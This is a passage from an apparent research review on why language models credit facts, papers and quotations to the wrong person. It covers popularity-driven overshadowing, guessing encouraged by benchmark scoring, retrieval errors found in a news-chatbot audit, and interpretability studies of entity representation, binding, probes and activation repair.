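| GPT-J 6B | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 32.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

Every model made more errors as the imbalance grew, although nothing in the training set was false. The same happened with dates, people's genders and questions containing "not".

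For the 2025 paper, the team replaced sentences with random strings of tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) and varied one factor at a time:

- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of popular examples divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that identifies the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token of seven, so $L = 7$.
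- Model size, $S$, ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from 10:1 to 100:1 adds as many errors as going from 1:1 to 10:1.

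### A worked example

Suppose a training set credits a famous researcher with a scaling laws paper in $P$ sentences for every sentence that credits an obscure researcher with a different one. Suppose also that Llama 2 7B learns these credits the way it learned the locations. Its results at 10:1 and 100:1 differ by 23.2 points, which fixes the line:

$$R(P) = 51.2 + 23.2 \log_{10}\frac{P}{10}$$

| Famous : obscure | Error rate from the line (%) | Measured in the location task (%) |
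|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2 (used for the fit) | 51.2 |
| 25:1 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 50:1 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| 100:1 | 74.4 (used for the fit) | 74.4 |
| 1,000:1 | 97.6 | Not tested |

The fit predicts the two middle rows to within about a percentage point, although it did not use them. If the model names the famous researcher in 90% of questions about that researcher's own paper, then at a ratio of 50:1 it would also name them in about 61% of questions about the obscure researcher's paper (0.9 × 67.4%).

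The line gives an impossible 121% at 10,000:1, so the real curve must flatten before that point. Gaps in fame that large are common on the web. The slope also depends on the model and the task, and is only about 10 points per tenfold increase for Pythia 410M learning dates.

### How solid the law is

Zhang and colleagues used the lines fitted on random tokens to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% in relative terms, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%. That is good accuracy for a rule derived from meaningless strings, though the sentences had the same mix of many popular examples and a few rare ones.

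The evidence on model size is weaker. The 2024 paper tested five Pythia models on random tokens. Averaged over the four ratios, their error rates were 77.3% for the smallest (160 million parameters), between 78.4% and 78.7% for the middle three, and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher error rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%. Most of the apparent size effect in that paper comes from comparing different model families, which also differ in their earlier training data. The 2025 paper reports a linear rise with size, but its account of the training is inconsistent. The main text describes training every model from scratch, while the appendix describes fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same data.

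The researchers attribute the mix-ups to over-generalisation. A model that sees a pattern many times learns to apply it broadly, and a short distinguishing detail gets lost in the compression. They support this explanation with a mathematical bound on how well a model generalises the popular pattern, which tightens as $P$ and $L$ grow. The bound agrees with the direction of the results but doesn't yield the logarithm.

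### Deleting the rare condition

One way to test for overshadowing is to remove the rarer condition from the prompt and see whether the output changes. If a model answers "Kaplan" both with and without the words "vs Model Architectures", it wasn't using those words.

Zhang and colleagues automate this by masking one token of the prompt $X$ at a time to get a shortened prompt $X'$, and then comparing the probability of each candidate next token $y$:

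$$\log\frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid X')}$$

A value near zero means that the masked word hardly affected that candidate. When used as a warning before the model answers, the full method was 18–53% accurate across the tests. That is modest, but asking the models whether they were confident scored 0–5%.

Their remedy, CoDA, then picks the candidate for which this ratio is highest, instead of the most probable one. Suppose the full title gives Kaplan a probability of 0.60 and Tay 0.20, and masking the distinctive words changes these to 0.80 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding picks Kaplan. The log ratio is −0.29 for Kaplan and 2.30 for Tay, so CoDA picks Tay, whose name depends on the words the model had underused.

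The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, in percent, for the two models tested.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of made-up events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Passages with a name swapped | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |

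These are large gains, but most answers in the last two tests were still wrong. CoDA made little difference on general question sets, gaining about two points on one and losing about two on another.

CoDA discards any token with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, so it can't choose the right name if the model gives that name too low a probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at where the right answer ranked when 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were confidently wrong. Its median rank was 5 or 6 for well-known facts and between 16 and 42 for obscure ones, where over a third of the right answers weren't in the top 100. If the wrong name has a probability of 95%, a token ranked 16th can have at most 0.33%, which is below the cutoff of 0.95%. CoDA would therefore rarely recover an obscure person's name when the model is confidently wrong.

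### Whether current large models behave the same way

Nobody outside the big AI companies can test the law on those companies' models, because the test requires counting facts in the training text, which the companies don't publish. Zhang and colleagues changed the length of the prompt instead. They asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, and it gave the correct answer, 0%. Its answer changed to 50% when they described the box at greater length, which made "dead" a smaller part of the prompt. This fits the law, but it is only one example.

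The most direct evidence on fame comes from multiple-choice questions. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Fame seemed to mislead the models, though not by much. Compared with randomly chosen wrong options, more famous ones lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering. Less famous ones raised accuracy to 67.3% for Claude and 64.6% for Gemini.

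Abdallah and colleagues make the stronger claim that, across 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the pull of famous options doesn't shrink as models get larger. They base this on a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option. But in the condition they used, the right answer is always the least famous option, so even a model that chose at random would show a strong negative correlation. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it barely changed when the wrong options were famous. Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with random wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones.

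Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a life that could fit either scientist, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models often knew the deciding fact when asked about it separately, but didn't apply it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models following the more frequent association, but their mathematical model assumes that the prompt doesn't favour either candidate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They note that a model may avoid such errors when its training text discussed the two candidates together, because it can then learn to use context to tell them apart.

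In *KGHaluBench* (2026), larger commercial models failed to recognise who or what a question was about 11.91% of the time, compared with 54.75% for models of 8–32 billion parameters. The gap was much smaller for errors in the details. These results are compatible with overshadowing, because the controlled experiments held the training data fixed, whereas commercial developers usually train bigger models on more text. Overshadowing probably still occurs in current models, but there is little reason to expect the 2025 formula to predict how often.

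### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Overshadowing requires a strong association, and a very obscure subject may not have one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in Llama 3 8B, errors driven by association occurred mainly on popular subjects and made up only about 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects. The model's wrong answers about obscure subjects must therefore have another cause.

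Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a language model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If many facts appear only once in a training set, many others are probably missing from it.

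The full bound on the error rate is:

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $k$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5%. With a billion examples and a small $\delta$, the bound is about 19%.

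The bound is less informative about who did something. If there are only ten plausible wrong names, the second term is 20%, which cancels the 20% share of facts seen once, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Authorship is also less arbitrary than a birthday, because a text's date, language and subject narrow the candidates. A model still can't reliably name the author of something that barely appeared in its training data.

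A model could say that it doesn't know, but developers have reasons to train it not to. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. Suppose a model is 30% sure that Tay wrote a paper. Under ordinary marking, naming Tay scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

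Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a rule in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because each mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. They show that current marking rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. Thelwall's journal test gives some support, since an instruction to guess replaced many blanks with wrong names.

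Rewarding models for guessing can explain why they name somebody when they should abstain, and overshadowing can explain why the name is so often a famous one from the same field. A wrong guess about an author usually credits a real person with somebody else's work.

A model may also guess wrong about a fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the most advanced models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. When a question reversed the usual order of a fact, the models could often pick the right answer from a list even when they couldn't produce it unaided. If this is right, more training text alone won't fix many of these errors.

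### Errors that people made first

The training text was correct in the examples so far, but Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that models reproduce some of them. A model that learns such an error perfectly will repeat it every time, and CoDA can't help, because the model isn't neglecting any part of the prompt.

Scientific discoveries often carry misleading names. In 1980, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and credited this "law" to the sociologist Robert Merton. L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits in calculus, came from Johann Bernoulli, whom the Marquis de l'Hôpital paid for his results. Writers who use the name aren't claiming that l'Hôpital discovered the rule, but they put his name next to it far more often than Bernoulli's, and this kind of imbalance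 produces overshadowing. The correction is well known, so it probably appears many times in a good model's training data, but a correction for a minor theorem may appear in only one specialist article.

Some pages credit a quotation to the wrong person. Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote "I will defend to the death your right to say it" in a 1906 book to sum up Voltaire's attitude, but many pages credit the line to Voltaire himself. People have often corrected famous misquotations like this one, and Kalai and colleagues say that the later stages of training reduce some common misconceptions. Later training is less likely to fix obscure misquotations, because the people who train and test models may not know about them.

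Databases can merge people who share a name before a model uses the data. *Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2023) describes how this happens. The riskiest cases are people with the same name from the same period and field, such as two geologists who taught at the same university. Automated accounts, which make 55% of all edits, can spread the error. If a library catalogue has mixed up two people, a program that copies its data into Wikidata copies the mix-up too.

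Wikidata editors can merge two entries almost automatically, but to separate them again they have to check every statement and link by hand. The community also worries more about two entries for one person than about one entry that combines two people. Of the pages where people request approval for automated editing, over a hundred contain words for duplication and three contain words for conflation.

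Nobody knows how many Wikidata entries merge different people. Pellizzari di San Girolamo counts warning signs, such as one entry with two identifiers from the same catalogue. For VIAF, a catalogue of authors used by libraries, there were 70,566 among 3.2 million entries, or about 2%. For ORCID, which issues identifiers to researchers, there were 2,708 among 1.8 million, or about 0.15%. These figures also include duplicates and errors in the catalogues themselves, so the share of merged people must be lower. ORCID's rate may be lower than VIAF's because researchers register for ORCID themselves.

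Misquotations and merged records usually spread by accident and over years. A planted page can cause a mix-up within hours, as the fake Bondi Beach article did, because a chatbot that searches the web may read it directly. The page only has to be among the few that the search returns, rather than outnumber the accurate pages in a training set. This is easiest just after an event, when few other pages cover it.

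### Answers from a neighbouring page

The best evidence on what goes wrong in retrieval comes from an audit by Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford. In February 2026, they asked each of six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news. About 88% of the 12,600 answers were right. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Errors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 581 | 38.8 |
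| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7 |
| Gave the answer in an unusable or inconsistent form | 137 | 9.2 |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5 |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8 |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5 |

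The 67 wrong-entity errors come to about one in 190 answers. That seems low next to the misattribution rates for quotations, but many of the questions asked for a number, a date or a time, so a wrong answer couldn't name the wrong person. The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots. In a one-day comparison without options, accuracy fell by 16–17 points.

The count of 67 wrong-entity errors is uncertain. The three models that sorted the errors each chose a different cause for 141 of them, and a fixed order of priority settled those cases. No human checked the sorting. The count also leaves out some answers that named the wrong party, because they went into other categories. For example, when asked which part of the Indian government houses its foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 selected the Ministry of External Affairs but then correctly explained that it was the Cabinet Secretariat.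 The researchers treat this as an error of form, but a user who looked only at the selected option would have the wrong organisation.

The second row probably contains more hidden misattributions. GPT-5 was asked in Russian which military roles appeared in the contract of a man named Nihad Ganiyev. It answered from a report about a "Nihad Rzayev", treated the two names as variants, and got one of the three roles wrong. It is unclear whether they were the same man. GPT-5 repeated the page accurately, but the page differed from the BBC's account, and nothing in the answer would have looked wrong to a reader.

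Retrieval also doesn't fully prevent errors that come from a chatbot's training. In the 123 errors in the fourth row, the chatbot had evidence but overrode it. Gemini 3 Pro did this most, in 21.2% of its errors. CoDA's swapped-name test isolates a similar problem. The researchers changed a name in a passage and asked a question that the passage answered, and Llama 2 7B gave the new name only 8.5% of the time. Newer models should do much better, but they can still favour a well-known name over the one on the page.

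The language of the question affects which pages a chatbot finds. In a test in six languages, chatbots' accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

A chatbot's access to publishers also affects which outlet it credits. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 almost never did and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, although every question came from a BBC story. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, suggests that these citation rates reflect the BBC's restrictions on AI companies as much as the quality of the search. A chatbot that complies with those restrictions has to get the BBC's reporting from another outlet,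 which then appears as the source.

The user can also introduce the wrong actor. In one altered question, Suzgun and colleagues stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil rights leader, was the one who had died. GPT-5 looked up the son's birth name and answered without mentioning that he was alive. Across 100 altered questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted the false premise 78% of the time but answered only 46% correctly.

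## What happens inside the model when it picks the wrong actor?

A model can pick the wrong actor by recalling facts about the wrong entity from its weights, or by mismatching people and acts that its prompt describes correctly. Researchers have studied both processes, mostly in open models much smaller than the leading chatbots. In a 2026 experiment on such models, a simple classifier could sometimes recover the right pairing from a model's internal state even when the model answered wrongly.

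### Recall and binding

Two questions can look alike and still need different processes.

- "Who wrote 'Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures'?" Without search results in the prompt, the model has to recall the author from its weights.
- "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Trained-in knowledge can't help here. The model has to link each person in the prompt to the right food, which researchers call binding.

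A chatbot that answers from web pages has to match the acts described on a page to the people named there, while what it learned about those people in training may favour a different answer.

A model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the activations on a word can't reflect anything that comes after it. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last position.

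Researchers often read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one kind of information. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How a name becomes one representation

Most names take up several tokens. One family of models splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", so these models have to combine the tokens before they can retrieve anything about him. The whole name only becomes available at the last token.

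Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from the activations at its last token. They copied those activations into the same model with no other text and trained a single input vector to prompt the model to write out the full name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but at most 9% of random three-token sequences, so models seem to handle names differently from random sequences.

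Morand and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce names, not whether they attached facts to the right person. How often a name appeared in public training text affected the results more than how many tokens it had. The last token of a rare name often held only part of the name, and the model had to get the rest from the original text. With that text available, the best model reproduced 93% of names. When models failed without it, they usually produced something close in meaning to the right name, which could be one way mix-ups begin.

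### Whether namesakes stay apart

"Georgia" can mean a country or an American state, and the tokens are identical. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models give such mentions different activations. The researchers ran about 160,000 sentences through five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and scored from 0 to 1 how cleanly each entity's mentions formed their own cluster.

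In Llama 2 7B, the two Georgias were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8. Across all ambiguous names, the model's score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. The five models scored 0.8–0.9 at their best layers, but only 0.66–0.8 on the opposite problem of recognising one entity under several names.

These scores may be somewhat too high. Since a model can't look ahead, Sakata and colleagues gave it each sentence twice and measured the second mention, after it had read the whole sentence. Ordinary text often introduces a person only once, with the description after the name, as in "John Stewart, a folk singer". They also could detect a confusion between two people only if both were in their data.

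In a second test, the researchers checked whether a model could use these representations. They asked Llama 2 13B "Does X refer to A or B?", with two candidates such as San Diego and San Francisco, and replaced the activations at "X" with those from a real mention of one candidate. Over about 7,800 entities, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time with activations from layer 4, the best layer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so if the model guessed whenever it didn't recognise an entity, it recognised only about 48% of them.

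Some of these failures probably come from transplanting activations, which doesn't happen in normal use. Accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well an entity's mentions were separated, so blurred representations may explain only a small part of the errors.

### Single neurons for single entities

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a single brain cell could represent one person, such as somebody's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent in language models. A neuron in a language model is a unit within a layer that responds to one pattern in the activations and adds its output to them.

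For each of 200 popular entities, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

The researchers then intervened on the neurons in two ways. The first reversed a neuron's response and tripled its strength. Doing this to the Obama neuron lowered a measure of the model's recall about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

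Second, they took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name in each with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and switched on the missing entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, so 63.3% is probably an overestimate.

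A single neuron can therefore largely determine whose facts this model recalls. One way conflation could happen is that a name activates the neuron for someone else, and the model then recalls facts about that other person. Yona and colleagues didn't test namesakes, but their published map of neurons includes a few suggestive cases. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

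The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers measured the response at the end of the name, so these neurons may partly respond to that word. The shared word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in other languages.

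This may not apply widely. The causal evidence was weaker in other model families, and even in Qwen2.5-7B, 69 of the 200 neurons failed the first test. Each entity had only two test questions. All the entities were popular, and a little-known person may well have no such neuron.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that a question asks for. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to speculate by default, and answers only when something inhibits this default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that respond to familiar names inhibit it. A feature is an activation pattern that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

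The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the relevant fact. The familiar name still switches off the refusal, and the model gives a confident wrong answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks and discover it secretly plans*, this could explain why models make confident errors about well-known people but decline to answer about obscure ones.

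Anthropic tested the explanation with an invented person, Michael Batkin. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude at first declined to answer a question about him. When the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity, it started making things up.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Adjusting these signals could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about entities it didn't. A follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that the intervention also worked on false knowledge. When asked in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the familiarity signals still affected that answer. The signals seem to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model's information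 is right.

This is a plausible explanation for some misattributions. If a user asks which paper a famous researcher wrote on some topic, recognising the researcher could lead the model to answer instead of declining, and to name somebody else's paper. Overshadowing could then affect which paper it names.

The mechanism may offer less protection when the question asks for a name. "Who said this?" comes with a quotation but no person's name that could register as unfamiliar. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 named so many wrong authors in the quotation test, although nobody has looked for these features in that model.

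### Three ways to look up a pairing

When the answer is in the prompt, the model has to find the right pair of names or facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that models combine three ways of doing this. They copied the activations at the last token from one prompt into another, just before the model looked up its answer.

The first prompt lists four pairs in order (Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea) and asks what Ann loves, so the correct answer is pie. The second prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The model would normally answer "tea". Its answer after the copying shows what kind of information the activations carried.

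| Mechanism | Information copied from the first prompt | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Look in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Look in the pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Look for the word "pie" itself | Pie |

Earlier researchers had mostly tested models with two or three pairs, and position explained those answers well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, with 20 groups of names and objects. In Gemma 2 2B, position still controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but it explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position.

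They describe the result with a formula that gives each group $i$ a score, where a higher score makes the model more likely to answer from that group:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each $w$ is a weight. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of only one group. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ is greatest around the middle of the list.

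If the width $\sigma$ is 0.5, the group next to the right one gets $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the right group's positional score. If $\sigma$ is 3, it gets about 95%, so position hardly distinguishes the two.

The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored about 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

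Word order determines which mechanism compensates for a vague position. If the answer comes last in its group, as in "What does Ann love?", the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism. For "Who loves pie?", it relies on the reflexive mechanism instead, because it processes "Ann" before "pie" and so can't store anything about pie on Ann's name. For questions where the answer came first, removing the reflexive term reduced the formula's similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term barely changed it. The answer often comes first in questions about who did something, since English sentences usually put the actor before the act.

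The experiment deliberately put the three mechanisms in conflict. In an ordinary prompt, they normally point to the same group, and the two more precise mechanisms can correct an imprecise position. The results therefore show how a lookup can select a neighbouring group, but not how often this happens.

Models are probably more likely to pick the wrong actor in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the formula still worked well at first. As the filler grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

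### How models learn to bind

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The networks learned to give each entity and its attribute a shared internal label, independent of the words. When the researchers swapped the labels, the networks gave the other entity's attribute.

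Less varied training data weakened this mechanism. Swapping the labels changed the answer 100% of the time when every token could serve as either an entity or an attribute, 44% of the time when each token always had the same role in training, and 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five tokens. The type of network made no difference, as even one without attention learned to use the labels.

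In a related task, networks trained on a small vocabulary with fixed roles did well on familiar data but failed when the roles were reversed, because they had learned only which tokens usually went where. Large language models train on far more varied text, so these networks' scores don't carry over to them.

### Slots for the current and the previous entity

News stories and agent logs often describe several actors in turn. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model keeps such descriptions apart. They gave 10,000 lists of eight characters to Qwen3-32B. Four sentences about each character implied a trait such as bravery or patience.

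While the model was reading about one character, a probe could identify that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy from the same tokens. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list. The model stored the current and previous characters in largely separate directions of its activations, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots.

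The slots have different uses. The model used the prior-entity slot to compare neighbours, such as to work out who came after Alice or whether two adjacent characters had conflicting traits. But when the prompt called for the tall character's name, the model used the activations at that character's own words. Changing the copy of that information in the prior-entity slot did not affect the answer, although a probe could have read the answer there.

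Some sentences seem to require two bindings on one word. An example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Both verbs in the first sentence come before "food", so the model can't link either person's act to its object until it reaches that word. If the model outputs that Bob prepares food, it has credited him with Alice's act. As with the swapped proofs, every name and object in the answer is real and only the pairing is wrong.

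Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with 100 such pairs of sentences and four questions about each pair. The model had to choose between the two objects immediately, so guessing would score 50%. A model that stored only one of the two links on each object and guessed the rest would score 75%.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, were the most reliable.

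Most models were nearly perfect when each link had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can carry its own link. The shared word therefore probably caused the errors, rather than the vocabulary or the number of people.

Nobody outside the companies can inspect Claude or Gemini to find out how they manage it. The models may store two links on one word, or spread the links over neighbouring tokens. The test prevented models from reasoning before they answered. A reasoning model can first rewrite the sentence as two simple ones, which probably makes this error rare in everyday use.

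### Wrong answers with the right pairing inside

You can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model lost the right pairing or had it and failed to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to measure how often the second happens. They call a failure "legible" if a probe can still read the right pairing from the activations when the model answers wrongly.

Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model then had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed every time, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. The researchers tested 16 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In each run they trained a probe on 200 prompts, chose the best layer with another 200, and measured the results on a final 200, so the probe couldn't score well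 by memorising the test.

Two of the models made too few errors to measure. For the other 14, the probe found the right pairing in 32.1% of wrong answers on average. Picking at random from the eight action words in the prompt would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the probe did better than chance by 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6).

The probe's success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded on 65.3% of wrong answers from OPT-1.3B but only 7.7% from Pythia-410M, which is below the baseline. It tended to succeed more often on wrong answers from models that were better at the task.

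To rule out the possibility that the probe was only picking up which words were in the prompt or which came last, the researchers kept the list unchanged and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. The probe's answer changed with the noun and beat the baseline by 0.371 on average, so it was reading information about the specific pairing.

### Detecting and repairing the error

Ravulapalli and colleagues then used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning sign. If $p$ is the probe's confidence in its own answer, the score is:

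$$c = \begin{cases} +p & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -p & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

A low score suggests that the model's answer is wrong. The score's performance is measured as the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On this measure, the score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 (0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence alone gave almost no improvement, so the benefit came from comparing the two answers.

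Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. This simpler method requires no probe, yet it scored only 0.025 lower than the probe, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

For the repair, the researchers changed the activations whenever the probe and the model disagreed. Let $h$ be the activations at the last token, $\mu_e$ the average activations for the answer the model gave, and $\mu_{\hat{c}}$ the average for the probe's answer. They moved $h$ from the first towards the second:

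$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

The main results use $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the change half as large as the activations. The method never uses the correct answer. The researchers tested it on eight models with a slightly different task, which had six pairs per prompt and a longer distraction. The figures below are percentages.

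| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 86 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 97 |
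| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 94 |

Accuracy rose in every model, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (range 6.6 to 28.0). Random changes of the same size fixed only 2–18% of wrong answers, so the direction of the change mattered. The probe is sometimes wrong too, and then the repair can spoil a correct answer, so a model that is already accurate has little to gain from this method. In Qwen2.5-14B, the repair fixed about six answers per hundred and spoiled about five.

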